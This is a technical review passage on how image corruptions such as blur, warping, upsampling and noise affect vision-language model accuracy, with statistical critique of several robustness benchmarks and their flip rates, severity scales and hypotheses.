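When Saxena and colleagues mirrored the MMMU-Pro images left to right, an average of 7.2% of answers across nine models changed from right to wrong, and 3.6% changed from wrong to right. The net drop in accuracy was 3.6 points, which hides half of the newly wrong answers. Recoveries on other questions don't help a user who now gets a wrong answer.

Flip rates need a stated denominator. For Qwen3-VL-8B under mild glass blur on MMBench, Saxena and colleagues give the flip rate as 11.7% in one place and 10.6% in another. The model's clean accuracy is 90.2%, and 90.2% of 11.7% is 10.6%. The 11.7% therefore seems to be a share of the questions the model answered correctly on clean images, and the 10.6% a share of all questions.

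A monotonicity violation records whether a milder level did more harm than a harsher one. With three levels, the indicator for one model and one corruption is

$$V_c = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \Delta_{c,\text{low}} > \Delta_{c,\text{mid}} \ \text{ or } \ \Delta_{c,\text{mid}} > \Delta_{c,\text{high}}, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise}.$$

The violation rate is the average of $V_c$ over models and corruptions. $V_c$ ignores size, so a reversal of one question counts as much as a reversal of a hundred. If a corruption had no effect at any level and the three scores differed only by chance, the violation rate would be five in six, because only one of the six possible orders rises at every step. A high rate is therefore weak evidence of a strange response to severity unless the drops are clearly larger than chance variation.

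### How much of a score is chance?

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ independently chosen questions correctly, the standard error of that share is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Saxena and colleagues used 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, about 20% of each benchmark. The standard error is 1.1 percentage points for 88% accuracy on the 869 MMBench questions, and 2.1 points for 35% accuracy on the 532 MMMU-Pro questions. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the interval for an MMMU-Pro score of 35% runs from about 31% to 39%.

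The MMMU-Pro scores may be even less certain. Three of the published clean scores (31.5%, 40.7% and 42.0%) don't match any number of correct answers out of 532, but all nine are possible with 324 questions. If the test used 324 questions, the standard error at 35% is about 2.6 points.

Drops are more precise than these figures suggest, because the model answers the same questions twice. Some questions are easy and some are hard, and a paired comparison removes most of that variation by looking only at the answers that change. Its standard error is

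$$\text{SE}(\Delta) = \sqrt{\frac{F + G - (F - G)^2}{n}}.$$

At the mildest level on MMBench, an average of 1.8% of answers flip from right to wrong and 1.1% recover. Comparing answers to the same 869 questions gives the drop in accuracy a standard error of about 0.6 points, whereas two separate sets of that size would give about 1.6. Even so, differences of a point or less are hard to tell from chance. Saxena and colleagues call a drop of up to 1 point benign, so a few questions can decide whether a setting gets that label.

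The RCE of 104% comes from a similarly small difference. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 24.1% with its worst corrupted images and 24.4% with no images, a gap of one or two questions. Saxena and colleagues describe corruptions with an RCE above 100% as "truly adversarial", but this result can't show that the corrupted images were worse than no images. It does suggest that they were no longer much use.

Fixed random seeds ensure that a second run selects the same 869 questions, but they don't remove this kind of error, because a different seed would have selected different questions, with different drops. The standard error is about a tenth smaller if the aim is only to estimate the score on the full MMBench set of 4,329 questions, because the sample already contains a fifth of them. The full error applies to questions outside the benchmark.

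The worst-case drop also tends to be too high, because it is the largest of 133 estimates, and an estimate is more likely to be the largest if chance has pushed it up. If 133 independent drops all had a true value of zero, the largest would still average about 2.6 standard errors above zero. At the average flip and recovery rates for mild corruptions on MMMU-Pro, that would be an apparent worst drop of roughly 2 points from corruptions that have no effect. The real drops share a clean score and a set of questions, so they aren't independent, but the upward bias remains.

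The bias is worst when several settings cause similar drops. For Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro, strong upsampling and strong elastic warping both lowered the score by 7.4 points and strong zoom blur lowered it by 6.5, so another sample could easily change which one is worst. These corruptions also harm the other models most, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop, but the 7.4-point figure is probably somewhat too large.

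### Choosing severities on one set of questions and confirming on another

The usual solution is to use one set of questions to choose the worst conditions and another to measure performance under them. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* with GLM-5.3, a language model without built-in vision. They connected it to the vision encoder of another model, Kimi K2.6, through a projector of about 50 million parameters, and trained only the projector.

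The first check was whether the combined system used its images. On 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions, it scored 62.89% with the image and 41.85% without, a visual gain of 21.04 points. The 95% interval for this gain, 18.50 to 23.64 points, comes from a paired bootstrap with 10,000 samples. For each sample, a program drew questions at random from the original set, with replacement, keeping the original number from every subject. It kept each question's two answers together and recalculated the gain.

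They then tried three strengths each of noise, brightening and reduced saturation, none of which made a clear difference. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.10, the "high" setting in the benchmark by Saxena and colleagues, changed accuracy by +0.35 points, with an interval from −1.50 to +2.20. All six noise and saturation settings scored slightly above the clean images. As with Qwen3-VL-4B, this may be because they were all compared with the same clean score, especially since GLM-5.3 sampled its answers randomly and ran only once per condition.

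To find out where the system does fail, Lee and colleagues set aside 180 questions, six from each of 30 subjects, using a rule that took no account of the answers. On these they tested stronger settings:

| Noise, standard deviation | Change in accuracy | Brightness multiplier | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0 points | 1.5 | −1.1 points |
| 0.25 | −5.6 points | 3 | +1.1 points |
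| 0.50 | −9.4 points | 6 | −11.7 points |
| 1.00 | −19.4 points | 12 | −16.7 points |

A setting went forward to a test on the other 1,550 questions if it lowered accuracy by at least 15 points and the interval for that drop excluded zero. Only the strongest noise and the strongest brightening qualified. In that test, noise lowered accuracy by 21.42 points (interval 18.39 to 24.52) and brightening by 17.48 (14.58 to 20.32). A Bonferroni correction widened each interval to 97.5%, so that the chance of both covering the true values is at least 95%.

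Both drops were slightly larger on the new questions than on those used for selection, so selection had not exaggerated them. With the heavy noise, the system scored 41.29%, almost exactly its accuracy with no image. The RCE is about 102% for the noise and 83% for the brightening. These figures are approximate because the visual gain was measured on all 1,730 questions and the drops on 1,550.

The design gives a sound estimate of the damage at two settings, but those settings were chosen because the damage there was so severe. Noise of 1.00 is more than twice as strong as ImageNet-C's harshest level, and few photographs are that noisy. For ordinary use, the more informative result is that accuracy held up at the moderate settings, where the intervals rule out losses of more than about 3 points.

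### Selecting the questions whose answers change

A model often gives the same answer to a benchmark question whether the image is clean or badly damaged. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs*, argue that such questions hide differences between models. Their benchmark, Bench-C, keeps the questions on which answers vary.

They started with about 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks and applied 19 corruptions at five levels. Three small models answered every version. For a question with $K$ options, let $\pi_k$ be the share of the five levels at which a model chose option $k$. The inconsistency of its answers under that corruption is

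$$\frac{1 - \sum_k \pi_k^2}{1 - 1/K}.$$

If the model chooses the same option at all five levels, the result is 0. If there are four options and it chooses "platform 4" three times and "platform 11" twice, the result is 0.64. Sui and colleagues averaged this result over models and corruptions, then added a measure of how different each question was from those already chosen. They kept the 849 questions with above-average totals. With all their corruptions, these questions make 80,655 test inputs.

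The selection makes comparisons more sensitive, but it removes most of the easy and stable questions, so a drop on Bench-C doesn't estimate the drop a user would see. The formula also doesn't account for whether an answer is correct, so a question that the small models guess at will score highly. It leaves out the clean image too. If the answer to a question changes at level 1 and then stays the same wrong answer through level 5, the question scores 0 for that corruption, although the corruption clearly did damage.

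Sui and colleagues also wanted a score that registers damage before the answer changes. For each input they take the probabilities $p_k$ that the model gives the options and compute two quantities:

$$S = \frac{-\sum_k p_k \log p_k}{\log K}, \qquad C = \left|\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{correct}\} - \max_k p_k\right|.$$

$S$ is uncertainty, from 0 when one option has all the probability to 1 when all options are equal. $C$ is the gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Their Robustness Alignment Score uses the changes in both from the clean to the corrupted image:

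$$\text{RAS} = -\Delta C - [\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+ - [\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+,$$

where $\Delta$ here means corrupted minus clean, and $[x]_+$ is $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Higher is better.

Suppose a model picks platform 4 with 90% confidence from a sharp photograph and with 55% from a blurred one. Accuracy is unchanged, but $C$ rises from 0.10 to 0.45 and the score is −0.35. If the model instead picks platform 11 with 95% confidence from the blurred photograph, $C$ rises to 0.95 and the score is −0.85, minus a small extra penalty for becoming more certain while getting worse.

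The last term of the formula is harder to defend because it lowers the score when a model becomes less certain and its confidence matches its results better. A good model should respond this way when blur has wiped out the digit.

Sui and colleagues say that their alignment score and the accuracy drop are "not highly consistent", citing Falcon2-VLM and mPLUG-Owl3, which swap first and third place. But over all 13 models, the two rankings have a rank correlation of 0.96. The score is more useful for explaining single cases than for ranking models. For example, under the mildest spatter, Idefics3's accuracy rose from 56.0% to 56.7%, or about six more correct answers on 849 questions, but its alignment score was negative, which suggests the gain was luck.

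They also report that the more accurate models tend to be more fragile. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest clean accuracy, 66.7%, and the largest drop, 11.5 points, while Emu3-Chat fell only 4.1 points from 35.2%. Much of this pattern depends on the models' clean accuracy. If guessing earns about 25%, Emu3-Chat lost 40% of its advantage over guessing and Qwen2.5-VL lost 28%, which reverses the order. Effective robustness accounts for clean accuracy differently, by comparing a model's accuracy on corrupted inputs with what its clean accuracy would predict.

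### Finding the strength at which answers begin to change

All the measures so far record the damage at a fixed strength of corruption. A tester can also look for the lowest strength that makes a difference. In the study of human vision, the smallest change a person can detect is called a just noticeable difference. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, looked for the same threshold in 20 models.

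Researchers showed a model an original picture beside a slightly distorted copy and asked whether there was a noticeable difference. They raised the distortion one level at a time, usually over 50 levels, until the model said yes. They accepted that level as the threshold only if the answer held for three levels in a row, to guard against a chance yes. They also used a second language model to discard replies whose explanation contradicted the yes or no.

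For blur, the average threshold was level 1.25 for GPT-4o and 1.24 for the 12 people who took the same test. For brightness, people noticed a change at level 8.9 and GPT-4o only at 20.3. For JPEG compression, GPT-4o had the lower threshold, at 41.3 compared with 52.7 for people on a scale of 100. No single conversion turns human thresholds into a model's, which is a further reason to distrust severity levels set by eye.

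The thresholds also reflect how well a model follows instructions. Several of the smaller models gave invalid replies more than 80% of the time, which raised their thresholds. Naming the type of distortion in the question lowered the threshold for blur by an average of 38% in the four models tested.

The compression level at which a model first detects a change in an image is not always a safe limit for its answers. Chen and colleagues define the threshold as a strength below which a model's responses stay the same, and they tested this by compressing the images in MME, a general benchmark, to about each model's own JPEG threshold. No answers changed for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did not detect a difference until level 98, which is close to the harshest compression possible, and at that level its answers changed in 16% of cases on average and in 33% of questions about celebrities.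 InternVL2.5-78B detected compression much earlier, at level 46, but up to 25% of its answers in a category changed at that level.

A model can therefore fail to report damage that affects its answers. Robustness is better judged by the threshold at which answers change, and the comparison question is a poor substitute for measuring that threshold directly. At level 41 (JPEG quality 60), four of the five models tested kept all their answers, while the fifth, InternVL2.5-78B, changed 2.7% of its answers about artworks and 5.3% of those about celebrities.

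For text, Chen and colleagues measured changes in the answers directly. They took 1,000 questions of more than 20 words from MMMU, the benchmark MMMU-Pro is based on, and altered characters, replaced words with synonyms or similar words, or inserted strings of random characters. The strength of an edit was the share of characters or words altered or, for insertions, the length of the inserted strings relative to the prompt.

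GPT-4o changed more than 30% of its responses under each type of edit, and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed the fewest. In flat stretches of the curves, stronger edits changed few additional answers, and Chen and colleagues interpret these stretches as just noticeable differences in text. This use of the term is looser than for images, because a flat stretch in the middle of a curve doesn't show where answers begin to change. Finding that point requires a baseline of repeated runs on the unedited question, since a model that samples its words at random can change its answer without any edit.

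## Which image corruptions hurt most, and is greater severity always harder?

Strong enlargement and strong warping do the most damage in the benchmark *VLM-RobustBench*, lowering models' MMBench scores by roughly 25 to 31 points. Darkening a photograph until it is nearly black lowers them by about 2. Saxena and colleagues, who built the benchmark, conclude that visual severity is a weak predictor of difficulty and that current models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". Both claims are partly right, but most corruptions do more harm as they get stronger, and much of the evidence for spatial fragility comes from a few corruptions, one of which may not do what its name suggests.

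### Results on two benchmarks

The March 2026 preprint covers 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. Its averages cover the nine models that answer immediately with an option letter. It reports separate results for the other two, which reason before answering. Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, for the version at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. That version repeats two main figures from the preprint, an average loss of about 8 points from mild glass blur and a largest loss of 34 points. All other figures here come from the preprint.

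Each model faced 49 alterations in 133 settings, while the questions and the expected answers stayed the same.

| Setting | Points lost on MMBench | Points lost on MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling, strong | 30.7 | 8.7 |
| Elastic warping, strong | 25.3 | 8.6 |
| Zoom blur, strong | 11.7 | 9.0 |
| Vertical flip (upside down) | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Colour inversion | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Glass blur, mild | 8.1 | 5.5 |
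| Horizontal flip (mirror image) | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Greyscale | 3.2 | 0.4 |

These are averages over the nine models. The first three rows combine the preprint's results for each model or family. All nine models had their worst MMBench result under strong upsampling, losing between 26.3 points (Qwen3-VL-4B) and 33.9 points (Molmo2-8B).

The losses on MMMU-Pro look smaller because the models gain so little from its images. Their average visual gain is 11.9 points there, compared with 46.7 on MMBench. Strong upsampling removes a similar share of that gain on both benchmarks, 66% on MMBench and 73% on MMMU-Pro. But colour inversion removes about a fifth of the gain on MMBench and only about an eighth on MMMU-Pro, perhaps because a diagram with its colours inverted is still easy to follow.

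Accuracy on MMBench fell by 1 point or less in 304 of the 378 combinations of a model with a mild corruption. Even the strongest JPEG compression lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.3 points for the Qwen3-VL models and 0.6 for the InternVL3.5 models. Other corruptions affected some model families much more than others. Strong shot noise lowered accuracy by 12.9 points for Gemma 3 and 12.4 for InternVL3.5, but only 5.1 for Qwen3-VL and 5.6 for Molmo2.

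The preprint gives two incompatible figures for strong darkening, an average loss of 1.6 points over all nine models and a loss of 4.0 points for the three Qwen3-VL models. If the published flip rates are correct, the 4.0 figure must be wrong, because only 3.1% of those three models' answers flipped from right to wrong, and the loss can't exceed that. Both figures are well below the 7.0 points that the same three models lost to mild glass blur.

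### What the operators do to pixels

Strong darkening multiplies every pixel value by 0.1, so a value of 200 on the 0-to-255 scale becomes 20. The picture looks almost black to a person, but its edges stay in place and each colour channel keeps about 26 shades, enough for a network to tell a dark digit from a slightly less dark background. Colour inversion, which subtracts each value from 255 as in a photographic negative, also keeps the edges. Solarisation inverts only the pixels above a threshold. At the mild setting the threshold is 200, so skies and white paper turn dark while the rest stays the same. Mild solarisation lowered MMBench scores by 5.6 points.

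ImageNet-C's glass blur smooths the picture slightly, swaps pixels with random neighbours and then smooths it again. Its strength depends on the width of the smoothing, the distance a pixel can move and the number of rounds of swapping. Saxena and colleagues' published schedule lists only the smoothing width, which is 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3 at the three levels. If the swapping is the same at every level, the "low" level would have the roughest texture, because the stronger smoothing at higher levels removes much of the scatter that swapping creates.

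Elastic warping moves every pixel by a random amount, with neighbouring pixels moving in similar directions, so straight lines turn wavy. The schedule lists movement parameters of 30, 80 and 180 for the three severity levels but omits the smoothing parameter, so it is unclear how local the warping is at each level. Qwen3-VL loses 0.8, 6.0 and 25.3 points on MMBench as severity increases. Saxena and colleagues did not test people on the same pictures, so part of the loss at the strongest level may come from images that nobody could read.

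The upsampling result is hard to explain. Enlarging a picture sixfold in each direction removes no detail, so a person would find the large copy as easy to read as the original. Shrinking a picture to 15% of its width and height destroys most of its detail, yet the models lost an average of only 7.4 points. The models also handle large pictures differently. Gemma 3's encoder resizes every picture to 896 by 896 pixels, which should nearly undo an enlargement, but Gemma 3 still lost 32.1 points.

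One possible explanation is that the program enlarges the picture and then keeps only a window of the original size. That window would contain one thirty-sixth of the scene, or about 3%, at a scale of 6, 11% at a scale of 3, and 44% at 1.5. Crops like these could plausibly cause the average losses of 30.7, 15.7 and 3.2 points. This is a guess, because the schedule lists only the scales and the word "interpolation", but the benchmark's code could confirm it or rule it out. Until someone checks, the loss of up to 34 points is poor evidence about what happens when software resizes a photograph.

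### Does a higher level do more harm?

Greater severity is harder on average. Subtracting the recoveries from the flips gives mean losses on MMBench of 0.7 points at low severity, 1.9 at middle severity and 4.6 at high severity. On MMMU-Pro, the mean losses are 0.4, 0.9 and 1.7 points. Large losses also become more common on MMBench, where accuracy fell by more than 3 points in 7% of the low-severity settings, 18% of the middle ones and 45% of the high ones.

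In individual curves, loss rises less consistently with severity. In an appendix, Saxena and colleagues report monotonicity violations, where loss falls as severity increases, in 30.2% of the curves on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. The average rank correlation between severity level and loss is 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro.

They take these rates as proof that visual severity is an unreliable guide to difficulty, but chance alone produces many violations when a corruption has little effect. Many corruptions have almost no effect at low severity, and on MMMU-Pro many have little effect at any severity, so a large share of the violations probably reflect score differences of only a few questions.

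Glass blur is a convincing exception, because the reversal is large and appears in several families:

| Points lost to glass blur on MMBench | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| InternVL3.5 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 10.7 | 8.2 | 5.5 |

The same downward trend appears in the averages on MMMU-Pro. The severity scale may be badly ordered. If the extra smoothing at higher levels undoes some of the scrambling, the pictures become easier for the models even though they look blurrier to a person. Rerunning the test with the smoothing fixed and the swapping distance varied would show whether the curve then rises.

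Saxena and colleagues' evidence is better when they compare different corruptions. Mild glass blur does more harm than strong darkening or strong JPEG compression, although most people would call it the least severe of the three. This comparison also depends on how the designers set the levels, and their "high" compression is mild by ImageNet-C's standards.

Degraded images sometimes raise scores. In *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied controlled degradations and style changes to benchmark images and found improvements for some models, tasks and individual questions. We should expect some individual answers to change from wrong to right. In *VLM-RobustBench*, the average gains were below half a point on either benchmark, and Saxena and colleagues sensibly draw no strong conclusion from them.

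### How much of the spatial fragility is real?

Some of the losses come from the scoring, because the expected answers stayed the same even when an alteration changed the correct one. Mirroring a picture changes the answers to questions about left and right, turning it upside down changes those about "above" and "below", and inverting its colours changes the answer to a question like "What colour is the train?" Both flips also make writing harder to read.

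Converting images to greyscale and swapping their colour channels both change colours but not shapes, and each lowers MMBench scores by 3.2 points. As a rough estimate, colour questions could therefore explain about a third of the 10.1 points lost to inversion. The share may be somewhat higher, because inversion also turns black into white and swapping channels doesn't. The flips have no similar comparison. Saxena and colleagues could settle this by removing questions about direction, colour and written text and recalculating the losses.

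Questions about image style have the largest average loss of any MMBench category, 5.3 points, but an alteration such as solarisation can change the style itself.

Only a few spatial operators do serious damage. On MMBench, accuracy fell by more than 10 points in 58 combinations of model and corruption setting, and Saxena and colleagues attribute 38 of these to operators that move or resample pixels. But strong upsampling, medium upsampling and strong elastic warping account for 27 of the 38. If the upsampling operator crops the picture, then in 18 of those 27 cases the model was being asked about a scene that was mostly missing.

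More familiar geometric changes did much less harm. Rotation by 30 degrees, shearing and tilted perspective were not among the five most harmful strong corruptions for any of the nine models on MMBench. For Qwen3-VL-30B, the fifth most harmful was a block covering the centre of the picture, which lowered the score by 5.7 points, so a 30-degree rotation lowered it by no more than that. Phone photographs are more often tilted than distorted into waves, so the rotation result is more useful for the traveller at the departure board.

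Another benchmark ranks the corruptions very differently. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MLLM-IC, which combines 40 types of corruption with 34 capabilities, such as recognising parts of objects or making logical deductions. It sets five severity levels by dividing a parameter's natural range into five. If a parameter has no natural range, the top level is the strongest value that leaves the picture recognisable to people, which makes the levels of those corruptions somewhat easier to compare.

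Qiu, Kan and colleagues also tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on a smaller version with 50 questions per capability. Average accuracy was 65.0% on clean pictures and 60.1% on corrupted ones.

| Corruption group in MLLM-IC | Average points lost, 11 models | Points lost, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 9.9 | 16.9 |
| Compression | 8.8 | 11.9 |
| Changes to texture, such as sharpening | 8.3 | 9.2 |
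| Noise | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Local changes of shape | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| Occlusion | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| Weather | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Colour | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Geometric changes to the whole picture | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Compression is the second most harmful group here, although it is almost harmless in *VLM-RobustBench*. Geometric changes are the least harmful. The two benchmarks use different models and questions, but the strength of the corruption settings probably explains much of the difference in results. Models tolerate compression only down to some quality setting, and a ranking of corruptions partly reflects the strengths that the designers chose.

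The harm also depends on which capability is tested. Increasing blur from the mildest to the harshest level reduced DeepSeek-VL's performance by 25% on recognising objects and their parts and by 17% on spatial perception.

Qiu, Kan and colleagues also compared artificial blur with real blur. They added motion blur to 4,913 sharp photographs that have really blurred counterparts, then used a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images. The distance from the really blurred set was 15.9 for the artificially blurred set and 22.9 for the sharp set. They call the artificial blur a faithful approximation, but adding it reduced the distance by less than a third.

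Both benchmarks fit a narrower version of the spatial claim, that models cope fairly well when a whole picture tilts or shifts but do worse when small details lose their shape. In MLLM-IC, local changes of shape reduce performance five times as much as geometric changes to the whole picture. In *VLM-RobustBench*, mild glass blur leaves objects' left-right positions and colours unchanged, yet it flipped between 7.9% and 14.2% of answers from right to wrong, depending on the model. Strong JPEG compression flipped between 0.8% and 4.3%.

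### Moving an object without changing the answer

A cleaner test of spatial robustness moves things only when the right answer stays the same. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with V²R-Bench, which varies an object's position, size, orientation and background. Its 428,000 images include altered versions of existing benchmarks, limited to questions whose answers don't change. They also include two simple tasks, naming an object from 90 classes and saying which of eight directions an arrow points in. The arrow task is an exception, because the expected answer has to change when the arrow turns.

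The 21 models did surprisingly badly. When the position varied, GPT-4o named the object correctly 31.5% of the time and gave the arrow's direction correctly 78.2% of the time. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 5.9% and 40.2%, and several models were close to the 1.1% expected from random guessing on the objects. The low object scores may reflect the test's small pictures or strict labels as much as the models' ability to recognize objects.

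They also make the robustness scores hard to use. One component measures how steady a model's score $M$ is over $N$ versions of an image:

$$C = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{v}\left(M(I_v) - \overline{M}\right)^2}.$$

A model that is wrong every time gets a perfect score of 1. When object orientation varied, Phi-3-Vision had an overall robustness score of 100 but an accuracy of 1.8%. Its consistency means little at that accuracy, as with BLIP-2 in the probe experiments.

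Seven models identified an arrow's direction more accurately when it was near the edge of the picture than when it was in the middle. Qwen2-VL scored 44.1% near the edge and 39.4% in the middle, and Llama 3.2 scored 35.9% and 27.2%. Fan and colleagues had expected the opposite, because earlier theory suggests that vision networks work best at the centre of an image.

LLaVA's accuracy also fell as the object shrank, but levelled off once the object filled only about 1% of the picture, or a tenth of its width and height. A platform number photographed from across a station is usually smaller than that. Fan and colleagues compare this threshold to the limit of human eyesight, but accuracy could also have levelled off because the model was guessing by then.

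### The patch hypothesis

Saxena and colleagues suggest that the problem begins when the encoder cuts the picture into patches. Glass blur and elastic warping rearrange the pixels within patches and across their borders, and resampling leaves interpolation artefacts, so the patches no longer match the ordinary ones the encoder learned. Darkening and compression keep the local layout, which would explain why they do less harm. Saxena and colleagues did not test this hypothesis.

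Several of the paper's results don't fit this explanation well. Rotating the image by 30 degrees changes the contents of nearly every patch, yet it harms Qwen3-VL-30B less than covering the centre of the image does. Colour inversion leaves every edge in place but lowers scores by 10 points. Strong shot noise lowers the scores of Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5 by more than 12 points without moving anything, although it does disturb the fine texture within a patch.

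A simpler explanation is that models do badly on pictures unlike those in their training data. Photographic negatives, upside-down scenes and frosted-glass textures are rare, while dark or compressed photographs are common. This would explain the inversion result, which the patch hypothesis does not. *Revisiting Visual Corruptions in LVLMs* (Qiu, Kan and He, 2026) divides corruptions differently, into those that damage shape and those that damage texture, and reports that the two kinds lead to different failures. Glass blur plausibly damages both shape and texture.

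Fan and colleagues also suspect the patches, but their measurements mostly implicate the projector. They trained probes to read an arrow's direction from the features before and after projection. For LLaVA-1.5, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.6% to 11.7%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. They interpret this as an irrecoverable loss of information, which can't be right, because the language model receives only the projector's output and the full model still scored at least 15% on arrows in every test they list, and about 40% or more in most. The probe was probably too simple to read information that the language model can still use.

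Qwen2-VL's probe stayed at 100% on arrows before and after projection. Qwen2-VL also cuts images into patches, so patches alone don't prevent a model from preserving information about direction. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to training the encoder together with the language model.

### Changes behind an unchanged answer

Accuracy measures only a model's final answers. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens inside a model when the picture changes slightly. The main experiments used Qwen3-VL-2B and four samples of 3,500 pictures from SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test about images. The researchers shifted, cropped, padded, rescaled and rotated each picture, and placed boxes of text on it, for a total of 24 altered versions.

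About 6% of the shifted versions and 12% of the rotated ones changed the model's answer. These figures include changes from one wrong answer to another and from wrong to right, so they are not flip rates in the sense used above. Shifting a picture had almost no effect on accuracy because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. In one sample of 27,944 shifted versions, 694 answers went from right to wrong and 618 went from wrong to right.

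At least one of the 24 versions changed the answer for 37.6% of pictures. This share depends on how many versions the researchers try. Each version changed 7.9% of answers on average, so if the changes had been spread at random across pictures, about 86% of pictures would have had at least one. The changes are instead concentrated in a minority of pictures, presumably those where the model was already close to choosing another option.

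Wani and colleagues measured how far altering a picture moved the model's final-layer values, relative to the distance between the values for two unrelated pictures. Shifting a picture moved the values by 4% of that distance, and rotating it moved them by 9%. Text overlays, including misleading instructions such as "Answer is B", moved them by 78%, but the misleading overlays still left about 81% of answers unchanged.

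The 78% figure needs some caution because it comes from the model's hidden values while it was writing a free answer, and a change of wording can move those values even if the meaning stays the same. Wani and colleagues therefore rely more on measurements taken just before the answer begins. In those measurements, similarity to the original was 0.87 for overlays and 0.99 for shifted pictures, where 1 means no change in direction. The overlays still stand out, but this measurement doesn't show that the model treated the picture as an unrelated one. Ordinary changes to the picture moved the hidden values only slightly by every measure.

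Overlays also differ from ordinary corruption because the model can read them. The misleading instruction changed 19.2% of answers, compared with 6.4% for random text and 4.3% for an empty box. Most of the changes caused by the instruction therefore come from what it says, and only a few from covering part of the picture.

One of their measurements bears on the patch hypothesis. If $z_i$ is the list of values for image token $i$, the difference between neighbouring tokens, summed over the whole picture, is

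$$E = \sum_{i \sim j} \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2,$$

where $i \sim j$ means that the two tokens are neighbours. Wani and colleagues reason that a change which breaks up local structure should raise $E$. Rotation lowered it, by an average of 73 with a standard deviation of 100, so neighbouring tokens became more alike. Blank corners left by the rotation might be the reason. Larger changes in $E$, in either direction, were more common when the answer changed, but this is a correlation. Wani and colleagues describe their analysis as diagnostic and don't claim to have found the cause.

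They favour an explanation based on how coarse shapes and fine details line up. Random noise confined to fine detail changed answers about as often as noise confined to coarse structure, and removing either one step by step lowered the model's confidence gradually. If a model needs the two to line up, a rotation or a warp could cause errors without erasing anything. This explanation is compatible with the patch hypothesis but doesn't require patches to be the weak point.

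The effect of an alteration also depends on the task. On POPE, which asks whether a given object is in the picture, the alterations made the model answer "no" more often. As a result, it claimed to see fewer objects that weren't there but missed more of the objects in the picture.

A small change to the shifting experiment would test the patch hypothesis. In Qwen3-VL, each image token covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Researchers could resize a picture to the model's input size and shift it by 32 pixels, moving the pixels that leave one side to the other. Nearly every square would keep its contents and only change position. They could then compare this with a 16-pixel shift, which would divide the picture into squares differently. If that division matters, the 16-pixel shift should cause more errors even though it is smaller.

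Researchers could do the same with glass blur by scrambling pixels only within the squares that the encoder uses, then repeating the scrambling with squares of the same size offset by half a width. Only the position of the damage relative to the patches would differ. If accuracy fell equally in both cases, that would count against the patch hypothesis and in favour of lost detail or unfamiliar texture. To separate those two, they could train the same model on scrambled pictures without altering its patches. If its accuracy recovered on new scrambled pictures, those pictures still contained the detail it needed.

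## How does the damage depend on what the image shows?

A blurry photograph may still show whether a platform is crowded when the platform's number is no longer readable, because people fill a large part of the picture, while the strokes of a digit may be only two pixels wide. Strong enlargement and warping did the most damage on the general benchmarks, but those scores are averages over many kinds of picture, which hide such differences. Four studies look at particular kinds: writing and everyday objects, documents and charts, scientific diagrams, and medical images.

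### Reading text and recognising objects

Blur should hurt reading more than recognising objects, and a little mathematics shows why. Any picture is a sum of light and dark waves. Broad waves, or low spatial frequencies, carry large shapes, while narrow waves, or high spatial frequencies, carry thin strokes and sharp edges. Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels multiplies the contrast of a wave that repeats every $\lambda$ pixels by

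$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2}.$$

Blur damages small text more than large objects. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels leaves 0.7% of the contrast in strokes that are 2 pixels wide and 2 pixels apart, but 99% of the contrast in a shape that repeats every 100 pixels. In a photo of a train station, this blur would erase a platform number drawn with such fine strokes but leave the train visible.

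Usama, Asim and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions*, compared the two tasks directly. They applied 19 corruption types from ImageNet-C, each at five levels, to the images for 5,000 questions from TextVQA and 12,578 from GQA. The TextVQA questions are about writing in photographs, such as the year on a calendar, and the GQA questions are about objects, their properties and their positions. They tested only one model, LLaVA 1.5, from 2023.

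They conclude that blur and snow do the most harm to reading. Their own figures for the harshest level mostly point the other way:

| Corruption at level 5 | TextVQA accuracy | Points lost | GQA accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 57.5% | – | 62.5% | – |
| Zoom blur | 45% | 12.5 | 51% | 11.5 |
| Pixelation | 45% | 12.5 | 45% | 17.5 |
| Motion blur | 51–52% | 6 | 53% | 9.5 |
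| Elastic warping | 51.6% | 5.9 | 49.3% | 13.2 |
| Impulse noise | 53% | 4.5 | 50% | 12.5 |
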